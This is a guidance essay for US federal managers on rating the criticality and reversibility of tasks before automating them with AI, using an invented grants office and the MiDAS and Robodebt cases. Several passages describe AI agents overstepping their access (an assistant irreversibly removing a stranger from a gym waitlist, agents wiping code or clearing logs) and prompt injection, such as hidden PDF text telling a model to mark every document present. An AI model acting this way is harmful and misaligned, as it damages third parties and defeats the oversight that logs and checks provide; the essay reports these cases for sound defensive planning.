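FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the main objection to the guidance. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that a tool can have a large influence on an outcome and still not be covered by the safeguards. One of his examples was AI that assesses, summarizes and recommends applicants. He nevertheless thought the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions.

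In a hypothetical example, an AI system ranks 400 job applicants. A manager reads the top 20 files closely, interviews five people and hires one. Her reasons are her own, and the record supports them. But the ranking alone ruled out the other 380 applicants, whose files she never opened. An auditor reading the hired applicant's file would find a well-justified decision and no sign that a better candidate was ranked 150th.

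On a strict reading, Kupor's conditions make this system high-impact, because no official reviewed the evidence on those 380 people. But an office that reviews all 400 files loses most of the time it hoped to save. It will be under pressure to review less while still claiming the exemption, and the allowance for summaries makes a cursory review easier to defend.

Staff cuts add to that pressure. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department lacked the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about AI agents in general, not hiring, and he wanted strict limits on their access. But an agency that can't spare people to approve an AI system's work is unlikely to have people to repeat it.

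Kupor's interpretation fits the footnote in M-25-21, and his conditions are more demanding than the headline suggests. A procedure manual can't show whether an office meets them, so before claiming the exemption, a manager should find out how often reviewers opened the source documents of applicants they turned away and how often they disagreed with the AI. (Rare disagreement could mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking. Planting some known errors helps tell which.) Without such evidence, it is safer to treat the ranking as high-impact and apply the seven practices. Even if the exemption holds, the agency must still apply veterans' preference correctly, protect applicants' data, accommodate people with disabilities and keep auditable records.

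The grants office can adopt one of Kupor's less demanding conditions. For AI that checks a hiring file for gaps before a job offer, he wanted staff to verify any flag that would remove a candidate by checking the source documents. If grants specialists did the same for every document listed as missing, they would catch the errors that hurt applicants without rereading every complete application.

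### Decisions that the law reserves for officials

Another limit, much older than M-25-21, comes from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998. The Act defines work as "inherently governmental" if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. This covers using discretion to apply government authority and making value judgments on the government's behalf. It normally excludes gathering information, giving advice, and routine internal services such as mail operations.

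Congress wrote the Act with contractors in mind. It doesn't mention AI, and M-25-21 doesn't explain how the Act applies to it. On a narrow reading, an agency that runs a system itself has not handed the work to anyone outside government. On a broader reading, using a vendor's model does hand work outside government, because the model is not a federal employee and the vendor helped shape how it decides. A cautious manager can apply the existing limits on contractors to AI, letting the system collect facts and draft options while an employee makes the judgment.

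That line has the same weakness as the exemption for hiring. In 2011, OMB's procurement office warned in Policy Letter 11-01 that a contractor can effectively preempt officials' decisions by being too involved or by producing work that is too close to a finished agency product. An AI ranking could also preempt their decisions if nobody has time to question it.

Some laws go further and specify who must decide or approve. In the grants office, this matters most for releasing payments. A certifying officer is legally responsible for whether a federal payment is correct and lawful, and may have to repay an improper one personally. An automated system can match the invoice to the award and flag a changed bank account, but it can't take over that liability. One officer may certify a large batch at once, so protection against improper payments depends heavily on the checks done before the officer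 signs.

Tax law requires a supervisor to personally approve many penalties in writing, but it makes an exception for penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the U.S. Tax Court applied the exception to a penalty that an Internal Revenue Service computer had determined without a human examiner. Removing the examiner thus also removed the requirement for a supervisor's approval. Congress wrote the exception in 1998, when such programs followed fixed rules, so it is a poor guide to what a language model should do alone.

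M-25-21 doesn't displace any of these laws. Vought said that officials keep their existing legal authorities and responsibilities. For each task that ends in a decision, the manager should ask the agency's lawyers whether a statute or regulation names the person who must make that decision, and whether that person may delegate it.

### Harm that the federal category can miss

The high-impact category mostly concerns rights and safety, so a system can fall outside it and still do serious damage to the office. For example, if an AI agent wrongly locks the payments staff out of their accounts, it is unclear whether the short delay to grantees' money counts as a significant effect on access to a program. If an agent deletes six months of correspondence from the grants database, the files might count as "strategic assets or resources", but M-25-21 gives little guidance on what that phrase covers.

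The security authorization covers part of this gap if the agency carries it out. Federal guidance also leaves gaps on privacy. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, selected ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in the use of AI and found that, as of January 2026, OMB's government-wide guidance did not fully address eight of them.

The category is also all or nothing, unlike Canada's graded impact levels. A use that wrongly delays a small grant and one that wrongly denies medical care can carry the same label and face the same seven practices. OMB told agencies to manage risk in proportion to the anticipated risk, but provided no scale for measuring it. The definition doesn't depend on whether the office could undo a mistake, either. A manager still has to rate criticality and reversibility for every task, including those that the lawyers and the chief AI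 officer have cleared.

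## How to rate the harm a wrong result would do

To rate a task's criticality, a manager imagines three failures: a wrong result, a late result, and no result. For each one, the manager writes down who would be hurt, how badly, and in how many cases a year it could happen. The task list already shows who relies on each output, so the manager can include harm that appears one or two tasks later. Someone who handles complaints or appeals can help, because the people who do a task often don't see the harm its mistakes cause.

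### A scale that agencies already use

Federal agencies already rate harm on a three-level scale, which NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004) explains. NIST, the federal standards agency, designed it for the damage that a security breach could do to an agency's operations, its assets or individuals:

- **Low:** The agency can still perform its main functions, though noticeably less well. Any financial loss or harm to people is minor.
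- **Moderate:** The agency performs its main functions much less well, or the financial loss or harm to people is significant, but nobody dies or suffers a life-threatening injury.
- **High:** The agency can't perform one or more of its main functions, or there is major financial loss, death or life-threatening injury.

NIST rates the harm from unauthorized disclosure, unauthorized changes and loss of access separately. Unauthorized changes correspond fairly well to a wrong result, and loss of access to a late or missing one. A loss that is minor for a federal agency can close a small charity, so the manager should adjust the scale by rating each failure from the position of whoever it hurts most.

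The office may be able to start from existing ratings. NIST also publishes a catalog of federal information types with suggested ratings and the reasons for them, and the agency's security staff have probably rated the grants database already. But NIST (2004) told agencies to review the suggested levels in the context of their own operations.

The invented grants office might rate its six tasks like this:

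| Task | If wrong | If late or missing | Worst likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing mail | Low | Low | A letter waits in the wrong queue |
| Checking for missing documents | Moderate | Low | A complete application looks incomplete |
| Answering questions | Moderate | Moderate | An applicant misses the deadline |
| Rejecting ineligible applications | High | Low | An eligible charity loses money it needs to stay open |
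| Releasing payments | High | Moderate | A thief receives a grant |
| Suspending compromised accounts | Moderate | High | An intruder stays in the office's systems |

Routing mail gets a low rating only as long as staff search for a missing form before they reject anyone. Suspending accounts is unusual because acting late is worse than acting wrongly, so a safeguard that slows the decision could do more harm than it prevents.

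The harm done by a late result can depend on the date. A grantee may not notice a payment that arrives two days late in the middle of the month, but may be unable to pay its staff if the same delay falls on payday. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) advises organizations to rank possible incidents by urgency as well as severity, and to identify what their essential functions depend on. It also recommends a business impact analysis, which estimates the harm an interruption would do. Many agencies already do one when they plan for emergencies, so a manager can ask for it.

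### When a minor task runs on a powerful system

These ratings cover the harm of doing a task badly. The system doing the task may be able to do much more harm, depending on what it has access to.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with CISA, the NSA and agencies from three other countries, describes a scenario in which an AI agent handles an organization's procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid delays, the organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker who takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

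A system can also misuse its access without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't undo the removal. Booking a gym class is a minor task, but the assistant had enough access to harm someone who had never used it.

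A manager therefore needs two ratings, one for the task and one for the worst thing the system could do with its access. The higher rating should determine how much protection the system gets. NIST similarly gives an information system the highest rating of any information it holds. If the grants office's mail router logs in with an account that can also edit grantees' bank details, the router is rated as high as releasing payments. The office could give it that level of protection, but it would be cheaper to give the router an account that can only move messages between queues.

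### Estimating the yearly loss

The three-level scale says nothing about how often the harm happens. For that, the manager can multiply four numbers:

*expected yearly loss = cases per year × error rate × share of errors that do harm × cost of each harm*

Here is the calculation for two of the grants office's tasks, with invented figures:

| | Answering questions | Releasing payments |
|---|---|---|
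| Cases per year | 50,000 | 400 |
| Error rate | 3% | 0.25% |
| Wrong results per year | 1,500 | 1 |
| Share of errors that do harm | 5% | 100% |
| Cost of each harm | $8,000 | $200,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$600,000** | **$200,000** |

The wrong answers cost three times as much in total as the payments, though most managers would worry more about the payments. Many small harms add up, and these are easy to miss because the loss falls on 75 separate applicants, some of whom may never learn that the office's answer was wrong.

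Payments still deserve more checking per case. Dividing each loss by the number of cases gives $12 per answer and $500 per payment. A perfect check on each case would be worth at most that much. If an hour of staff time costs $60, the office could justify spending a working day on every payment but only 12 minutes on every answer. The office might do better to check only the answers about deadlines and eligible costs, where a mistake is most likely to be expensive.

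The formula needs a separate calculation for each kind of mistake. In *Risk Management in the AI Era*, a guide for public managers, Bullock and Young (2020) recommend setting acceptable failure rates that cover both making the wrong choice and failing to make the right one. When the grants office screens applications, it can reject an eligible charity or let an ineligible one through. The first mistake hurts the charity, while the second wastes the panel's time and may send public money to a group that shouldn't get it. A system could make fewer mistakes overall but reject more eligible charities, and a single error rate would not show this.

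The least certain number is usually the share of errors that do harm, because few offices check what happened to people who got a wrong answer. If the true share for the grants office were 1%, the wrong answers would cost $120,000 a year, less than the payments. At 10%, they would cost $1.2 million. A manager should run the calculation with a low and a high guess to see whether the ranking of the tasks changes. The error rate is easier to establish because the office can measure it.

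Some harms, such as the distress of a false accusation, have no sensible price. Crichton and colleagues recommend using both qualitative and quantitative measures of risk where appropriate. The manager can write the dollar estimate next to the low, moderate or high rating.

### Where the average misleads

Expected loss is an average over many years, and an office can have a very different year from the average one.

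**Rare disasters.** The grants office expects one wrong payment a year on average. If the errors are independent, the office has a 37% chance of a year with none and a 26% chance of a year with two or more. After a year with no errors, it could easily conclude that the checks are unnecessary.

The problem is worse for rarer events. Suppose a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of publishing every applicant's bank details, which would cost $100 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, half that of the payments. But in any given year the office will lose either nothing or $100 million, which it can't pay. The manager should record the worst credible outcome separately, and a high rating for it should stand even if the expected loss is small.

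**Repeated errors.** If staff make unrelated mistakes on 3% of 50,000 answers, the number of wrong answers will fall between about 1,420 and 1,580 in almost any year. Now suppose one model writes all the answers, and each year there is a 3% chance that someone loads an outdated rulebook and nobody notices. Most years will have no errors, but in a bad year all 50,000 answers will be wrong. If the same share of wrong answers does harm, the loss that year will be $20 million. The expected annual loss is $600,000 in both cases.

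Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how much damage one repeated error can do. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the Department of Human Services took welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings. If the estimate didn't match what they had reported, the system automatically raised a debt. This was unlawful, and 526,000 people received debt notices. The scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016, according to the legal magazine LSJ. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from an Australian financial regulator, says the government faced heavy public criticism by the end of that year but continued the scheme until November 2019.

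A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* pointed out that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system"; it followed a fixed calculation. But an AI model can also repeat a mistake across every case, and the mistake may be harder to find than a division by 26. Mass errors bring costs that the formula leaves out. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme counted not only the canceled debts but also the cost of inquiries, expert help to repair the scheme and settling a class action.

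People can repeat errors too, for instance if a training manual is wrong, though some of them may notice that the instructions make no sense. A single system has the advantage that one correction fixes every later case, so it is important to find the error early. A manager should estimate how many cases the system would handle before anyone noticed the error.

Adding a second model as a check may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model could overlook many of those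 that remain.

Shared errors also matter to people who apply in more than one place. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that being able to apply elsewhere protects people less when every organization relies on the same model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random.

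That comparison probably overstates the harm, because some applicants were a poor fit for the job and careful human recruiters would also have agreed to reject them. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline the researcher chooses and on which models and questions the study includes. In practice, a program manager mainly needs to know whether a rejected applicant has another real chance. If other funders use similar models, a wrong rejection does more harm than is apparent from inside one office.

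**Harm that falls on one group.** An overall error rate can hide a much higher one for some people. Suppose 2,000 of the grants office's 50,000 questions arrive in Spanish, and the system gets 30% of those wrong but fewer than 2% of the rest. The overall rate is still 3%. Robodebt had a similar flaw. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by a researcher who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explains that averaging assumed steady earnings all year, so it was likely to be wrong for students and people who didn't work standard full-time hours.

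Bullock and Young describe two ways an AI system can treat some groups worse than others. A system that learns from an agency's past decisions can learn the prejudices in them, and it may do worse on groups that were rare in its training data. They also argue that it is fair to compare the system with the actual performance of the agency's staff, which can be very uneven, rather than with perfect equality. The manager should run the formula separately for any group that might fare worse, and shouldn't let good results for everyone else cancel out the harm.

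**Input from strangers.** An error rate measured on ordinary cases doesn't show how often a system will fail when someone is trying to cause errors. A language model may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware. In the grants office, an applicant could hide white text in a PDF instructing the model to mark every document as present. Someone who finds a trick that works can reuse and share it, so a system with a 1% error rate in testing could fail nearly every time when an attacker uses it.

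All six of the office's tasks are exposed to manipulation to some extent. Even a security alert can come from a stranger, who might repeatedly fail to log in as the payments officer to get the officer locked out. For each task, the manager should ask who supplies the input, what they could gain by manipulating the system, and what the system could do if they succeeded. A manipulated mail router could only misfile a letter if all it can do is choose between five queues, but it could do far more harm if it can also open links and edit records.

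### Whether discretion is a better guide

Bullock and Young propose a different way to decide what to automate, based on two characteristics of a task. The first is discretion, or how much judgment the task takes, which depends on how uncertain the situation is. The second is the task's level in the organization: whether front-line staff do it, whether it involves several units, or whether it involves other institutions. Data entry and issuing permits are front-line tasks that take little discretion. Placing children in foster care takes a moderate amount, and responding to emergencies takes a lot.

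They consider discretion the strongest guide to how an agency should use AI. Tasks with little discretion are the most suitable for full automation, because AI is likely to be faster, cheaper and more accurate than people, who make mistakes when they are bored. For tasks with medium discretion, AI should support a person's decision. For tasks with the most discretion, AI should gather data and find patterns while people stay in charge, for both technical and political reasons. Officials have to balance conflicting goals, and the public wants a person to be accountable for decisions that create winners and losers.

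This works for much office work, but it fails for tasks that need little discretion but where a mistake can do great harm. Matching a bank account number to an award record takes no judgment, yet a mistake could send $200,000 to a thief. Checking a permit application against a list of requirements is much the same job whether the permit is for a bake sale or for storing explosives.

Robodebt looks like another counterexample, since dividing by 26 takes no discretion. Bullock and Young could reasonably answer that the real task was deciding whether someone owed money, which is uncertain when earnings vary from week to week. The scheme removed the judgment the task needed. A manager who uses their criterion should therefore ask how much discretion the task requires, regardless of how little the software allows.

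A task's level in the organization is a weaker guide. Suspending a staff account is a front-line security task, but it can stop the whole office from paying its grantees. Bullock and Young note that executives do some routine tasks and that front-line staff often meet situations no procedure covers. They base their recommendations for using AI only on how much discretion a task requires.

They do consider harm. They tell managers to set acceptable failure rates and to judge any tool on its fairness and legitimacy as well as its efficiency. They also based their advice on what AI could do in 2020, and expected the boundary between AI and human judgment to keep moving. It has moved a long way. Current models can draft a strategic plan or weigh conflicting evidence, so a task no longer has to involve little discretion for AI to do it well.

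The amount of discretion a task involves still affects how easily an office can tell whether the work is right. An account number either matches or doesn't, so the office can easily test thousands of cases. But two experienced officials may disagree about which of two charities deserves a grant, so an error rate for that task would mean little. A manager should consider discretion when judging how far to trust the test results, and criticality when deciding how much protection the task needs. An office that considered only discretion might keep a person choosing photos for the newsletter while a system paid out grants unchecked.

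## How to rate whether a mistake can be undone

Two tasks with the same criticality can need very different protection if the office can undo mistakes in only one of them. CISA, the NSA and their partner agencies advise putting reversibility ahead of efficiency, and Canada's impact levels take it into account. To rate it, a manager has to separate three kinds of undoing:

- restoring the record, so that the database shows the right facts again
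- reversing the legal decision, so that the person no longer owes the money or can compete for the grant
- repairing what happened to the person in the meantime

An office can correct its record and its decision without repairing the harm to the person. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) concerned a man who had collected unemployment benefits until March 2014. According to the facts alleged, the state told him in December 2014 that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the state took his tax refund in June 2015, before reviewing what he had submitted. In September it declared its own findings "null and void", and it later returned all the money. Although the record and the decision were then correct, the court let him sue for damages because no other adequate remedy existed for someone who had lost property without a fair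 process.

### A test based on time

A mistake is reversible only if

*time to detect it + time to repair it < time until the harm is permanent*

Suppose the invented grants office pays a grant into a thief's account, and the thief withdraws the money after 3 days. The office discovers the error after 30 days, when the real grantee asks where the payment is, and the bank needs another day to return whatever is left. The payment is irreversible because the money is gone before day 31, when the bank could return it. The office can correct the account number in its database in a minute, but that doesn't recover the money.

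Now suppose the office holds each approved payment for 5 days. On day 2, someone confirms the account by calling the grantee at a phone number already on file. Canceling a payment takes a day, so the office can stop a wrong one by day 3, two days before the money leaves. The system makes as many errors as before, but the office can now undo the ones the call reveals.

Holding a payment only delays a theft unless someone checks the payment during the hold, and the check will miss some errors. With the invented figures used earlier, the office makes 400 payments a year and expects one wrong payment, costing $200,000. If the call catches 80% of wrong payments, the expected yearly loss falls to $40,000. At half an hour per payment and $60 an hour, the calls cost $12,000 a year. Grantees also wait five days longer, unless the office starts each payment five days earlier.

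The other 20% of wrong payments still can't be undone, so it is better to record the share of mistakes the office can undo in time than a plain yes or no. An average detection time can also mislead. If the office finds half the errors in a day and half in two months, the average is about a month, which describes neither group.

These are invented times for all six of the office's tasks, before it adds a payment hold:

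| Task and mistake | Time to detect and repair | Time until the harm is permanent | Can the office undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing mail: a budget form goes to the wrong queue | 6 days | 20 days, when rejections go out | Yes |
| Checking documents: a form that is there appears as missing | 4 days | 20 days, when rejections go out | Yes |
| Answering questions: an applicant gets the wrong deadline | Often never detected | 10 days, when the real deadline passes | Rarely |
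| Rejecting applications: an eligible charity gets a rejection | 21 days, including an appeal | 30 days, when the panel picks winners | Yes, if the charity appeals |
| Releasing payments: a thief gets the money | 31 days | 3 days | No |
| Suspending accounts: a colleague loses access | 2 hours | 8 hours, if payments are due that day | Yes |
| Suspending accounts: an intruder keeps access | Weeks | Minutes, if the intruder copies files | No |

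Suspending accounts needs two rows because the office can restore access to a colleague it wrongly locked out, but it can't recover files stolen through an account it left open. This favors locking the account first and investigating afterwards. The rating for rejections holds only if the charity receives the letter, understands it and complains.

### Ways to make a task more reversible

A manager can change any of the three times in the test, or limit how many cases a mistake reaches.

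| Method | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Nothing takes effect until a person accepts it | Staff time on every case, and a queue when staff are busy |
| Delays | The office has longer to find a mistake | Everyone waits, including the people whose cases were right |
| Backups | Staff can restore a damaged record quickly | Storage, practice restores, a second copy of private data to protect, and the loss of work done since the last copy |
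| Small batches | Fewer cases go wrong before someone notices | A slower start, and staff time to check each batch |

The benefit of small batches depends on how quickly someone notices mistakes. If a faulty system sends 50 letters a day and nobody notices the fault for 30 days, 1,500 people get a wrong letter. It makes sense to check the first 50 letters immediately and send a larger batch each time the results are good. If the office instead waited 30 days for complaints after each batch of 50, it could send only about 600 letters a year.

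A delay does the least harm when the person who could be hurt loses nothing by waiting. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia's benefits agency generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. The agency gets its money later if the debt is real, and someone who owes nothing keeps their money throughout. Similarly, US law requires a state to give someone 60 days to present evidence before it takes their federal tax refund to recover benefits it says they obtained by fraud. The plaintiffs in the Michigan case alleged that the state's system did not allow for this.

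Automation often removes delays that nobody had thought of as safeguards. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex systems. Perrow argued that when the parts of such a system depend closely on one another and leave little spare time, people may struggle to understand an error, let alone respond to it. In the grants office, a misrouted budget form might once have sat in a tray for a week until a colleague recognized it. If software routes the mail, checks the documents and sends the rejection within a minute, the colleague has no chance to spot the form first. The office can keep the faster routing and checking but add a pause before sending the rejection.

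### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked. When an employer's wage report didn't match a person's claim, the system issued a questionnaire. If the person didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, the system made a finding of intentional fraud by default. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also indicated the mistake was unintentional. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. If nobody appealed within 30 days, the system demanded payment and then started seizing tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of the person's wages.

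Appeals were supposed to catch mistakes before the agency took any money. But the agency posted many notices to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended, and mailed others to old addresses, so many people learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal. Those who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016).

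The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud cases that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported that the computer had resolved 40,195 of them by itself, and that reviewers reversed 85% of those findings. An investigator had also worked on the other 22,589, and reviewers reversed 44% of those. In total, the state withdrew about 44,000 findings. (An often-quoted error rate of 93%, which The Washington Times (2017) reported, comes from an earlier and smaller review.)

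These rates don't mean that 85% of the people owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received too much money but had not intended fraud. Its interim figures, which covered about half of the cases with staff involvement, raise some doubt about that, because 72% of the reversals were of findings the agency had reached by averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). This averaging had the same flaw as Robodebt's, and the US Department of Labor disallowed it.

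The 44% figure is a reason not to rely on human review alone. Staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the computer, so a person who followed the procedure correctly would repeat the computer's mistakes. A consulting firm had recommended that MiDAS only draft decisions for an examiner to review. That would have been safer, but an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the draft, which would have made agreeing easier.

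Correcting the false fraud findings took far longer than discovering them. By the spring and early summer of 2014, administrative judges were seeing documents that disproved fraud findings, according to Government Technology. The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and finished its review in August 2017. It owed $20.8 million in refunds. In February 2019, the State of Michigan asked the public to help find about 500 people who had not collected theirs (*State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). In January 2024, a decade after the first findings, a court gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

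Refunds couldn't repair some of the damage. Michigan Public (2017) reported that the state had brought criminal charges against 186 people and then dropped them. Three of the five plaintiffs in the federal case filed for bankruptcy and listed the agency's claims among their debts. One of them was billed $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. The court didn't decide whether these debts caused the bankruptcies, but withdrawing a finding years later doesn't undo a bankruptcy.

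### Robodebt's eleven-year repair

Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose averaging error the previous section described, also left the people it accused to detect its mistakes. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the agency invited people to prove that its averaged figure was wrong, and demanded repayment if they couldn't. Some of the alleged debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so by the time the agency made a mistake, a person might have long since thrown away the payslips needed to correct it.

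According to *Accountability and justice*, an Australian inquiry report, the government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The 526,000 mentioned earlier comes from press coverage of the royal commission. These debts had no single error rate like Michigan's. The royal commission found the results "frequently inaccurate", but a debt that rested only on averaging was unlawful even if the person had received too much.

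Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme started. The department in charge of social security policy had advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015, and that another intentionally misled the government's ombudsman in 2017. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 but restarted it after the ombudsman concluded in April that it was lawful. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal had meanwhile ruled against averaging in many individual cases.

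A mistake is fully detected only when someone who can stop the system accepts that the system is wrong. In both Michigan and Australia, people hearing appeals found the fault long before the program ended. Australia's royal commission recommended a procedure for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues. A small office can do this by sending every successful appeal to the person who can pause the system.

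The government reduced the debts to zero in 2020 and settled a class action. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people received about A$112 million from that settlement in 2022. The case then reopened because of evidence from the royal commission, and in June 2026, eleven years after the scheme began, a court approved another A$475 million. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share it, an average of A$3,800 each. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who didn't register by March 6, 2026 could not claim. The New Daily put the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the value of the debts the government had raised.

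The New Daily also reported that some people went without food or took their own lives as a result of the scheme, harms that no settlement can undo. *Accountability and justice* adds that the scheme made many people less willing to trust or deal with government services, so some may since have gone without help they were entitled to.

MiDAS and Robodebt both followed fixed rules and were not modern AI. The federal judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The two cases are evidence of how hard it is to undo decisions made in bulk, but not much evidence of how accurate a current AI model would be. Mistakes by a language model could be even harder to repair. When a fixed rule is wrong, the office can search for every case where it applied the rule, but a model's mistakes may have no common cause, and then someone has to reread all the files.

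### Actions that look reversible

Some actions can be undone only in the office's own records. If the grants office publishes applicants' bank details and dates of birth, it can take the page down in a minute, but it can't delete the copies that strangers have already downloaded. The applicants can change their account numbers but not their dates of birth. The harm from disclosed data becomes permanent almost immediately, so faster detection barely helps, and the office has to restrict what the system can read and send.

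A correction may also fail to reach everyone who relied on the mistake. Suppose the grants office wrongly marks a charity as barred from funding and fixes the entry the next morning. If another agency copied the wrong entry overnight, the charity may still lose a grant there. The manager should find out which other systems receive a record before rating the task as reversible.

Deleted data can sometimes be recovered. Jackson lists news reports of AI agents that wiped companies' code, which a company can restore if it has a recent backup that the agent couldn't reach. When Michigan moved its records to MiDAS, however, some were corrupted or lost, and Government Technology reported that the agency couldn't reproduce them even from the old system. People accused of fraud then had to show judges documents that they had already sent to the agency.

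An office needs its log, the record of what a system did and when, to find and repair other mistakes, so deleting the log should not be rated as harmless even though it hurts nobody directly. If an agent changes 300 grant records, 20 of them wrongly, and then clears its log, staff may not know which records to check. An office that never kept a log has the same problem. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022) observed that many government systems produce a result without recording the rules and data behind it, so staff have to reconstruct the decision by hand if someone challenges it. The usual remedy is to send the log to separate storage where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. This costs money and gives the office another store of personal information to protect.

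### Whether the office could go back

The decision to automate can become irreversible too. An office that has let its specialists go and signed a long contract may be unable to do the task without the system, even if the system turns out to be bad.

Michigan's experience shows that an agency can undo automation, but slowly. The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, gave the decisions back to trained staff, and reviewed the old cases in about two years. Replacing the underlying computer system, MiDAS, was much harder. In January 2024 the agency was still using it and expected a replacement to be fully working in 2025. A vendor had configured almost all of MiDAS and trained the agency's employees to use it, which probably made it harder to replace, though replacing a large government computer system is slow in any case.

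The Government of Canada warns that staff lose practice when work is automated, but good measurements of how quickly an office loses its skills are hard to find. After Robodebt, the royal commission recommended more face-to-face help, more social workers and a study of whether the benefits agency should set up its own training college. These recommendations suggest that the agency lacked people who could do the work well, but they don't show how much of the shortage came from automation. Andrews also wrote that front-line staff often can't work out why software reached a decision, and that vendors' confidentiality terms may prevent anyone from examining it.

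A manager can apply the time test here too. Suppose the grants office uses a vendor's system to reject ineligible applications, and the vendor can end the service with 90 days' notice. Hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average, according to OPM, and the office estimates that a new specialist needs another 180 days of training. A replacement would therefore take 267 days, leaving the office with nobody ready to do the work for about six months. If the contract required a year's notice, the office could have a trained specialist ready before the service ended.

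Longer notice will probably raise the price. The contract should also let the office take its data, logs and written rules with it in a form another system can read. The office could keep a few specialists and have them handle one application in ten without the system, so that someone can train the new staff. This would give up roughly a tenth of the labor savings.

Agencies don't need to keep staff who can take over by hand for every task. No agency keeps clerks who could write out millions of benefit checks, because it can move to another computer system if one fails. Switching may also be easier with general-purpose AI models than with a custom system like MiDAS, if the office owns the instructions it gives the model and a set of test cases with known answers. But those answers go out of date when the rules change, so someone in the office has to know the work well enough to write new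 ones.

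## Measuring how well people do the task and comparing AI with them

Criticality and reversibility describe what happens when a task goes wrong, but not how often people get it wrong now. Many offices probably don't know their error rate, because a count of finished cases doesn't show how many were right. Without that rate, a manager may compare an AI system with perfect performance rather than with the people who do the task now.

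### Why the comparison should be with people

The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai argued in *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022) that an agency should ask whether AI would do a specific task better than the present process, not whether AI makes mistakes. People get tired, forget things and favor evidence for what they already believe, and groups often make these faults worse. For example, officials who process Social Security disability claims reach markedly different results. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai described the choice as one between "human algorithms or digital ones".

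Their evidence that AI does better is less solid. It includes an estimate that a model advising on bail could cut jailing by up to 42% with no more crime, but that is a projection, not a result from a working court. They accept that AI will lose some of these comparisons, and they set four conditions that an agency must meet before replacing people:

- it has the money, expertise, computing power and security to build, test and oversee the system
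- it can state its goal, and any tradeoffs, with mathematical precision
- it has plenty of relevant data in digital form
- the data resemble the cases that the system will handle

Coglianese and Lai had in mind systems that an agency trains for one purpose. A general-purpose language model is already trained, and an agency can give it an instruction as vague as "be reasonable", so the agency can now build a system without a clear goal or past cases. It still needs both to find out whether the answers are right. These conditions are easier to skip than they were in 2022, because the model will produce plausible answers whether or not the agency meets them.

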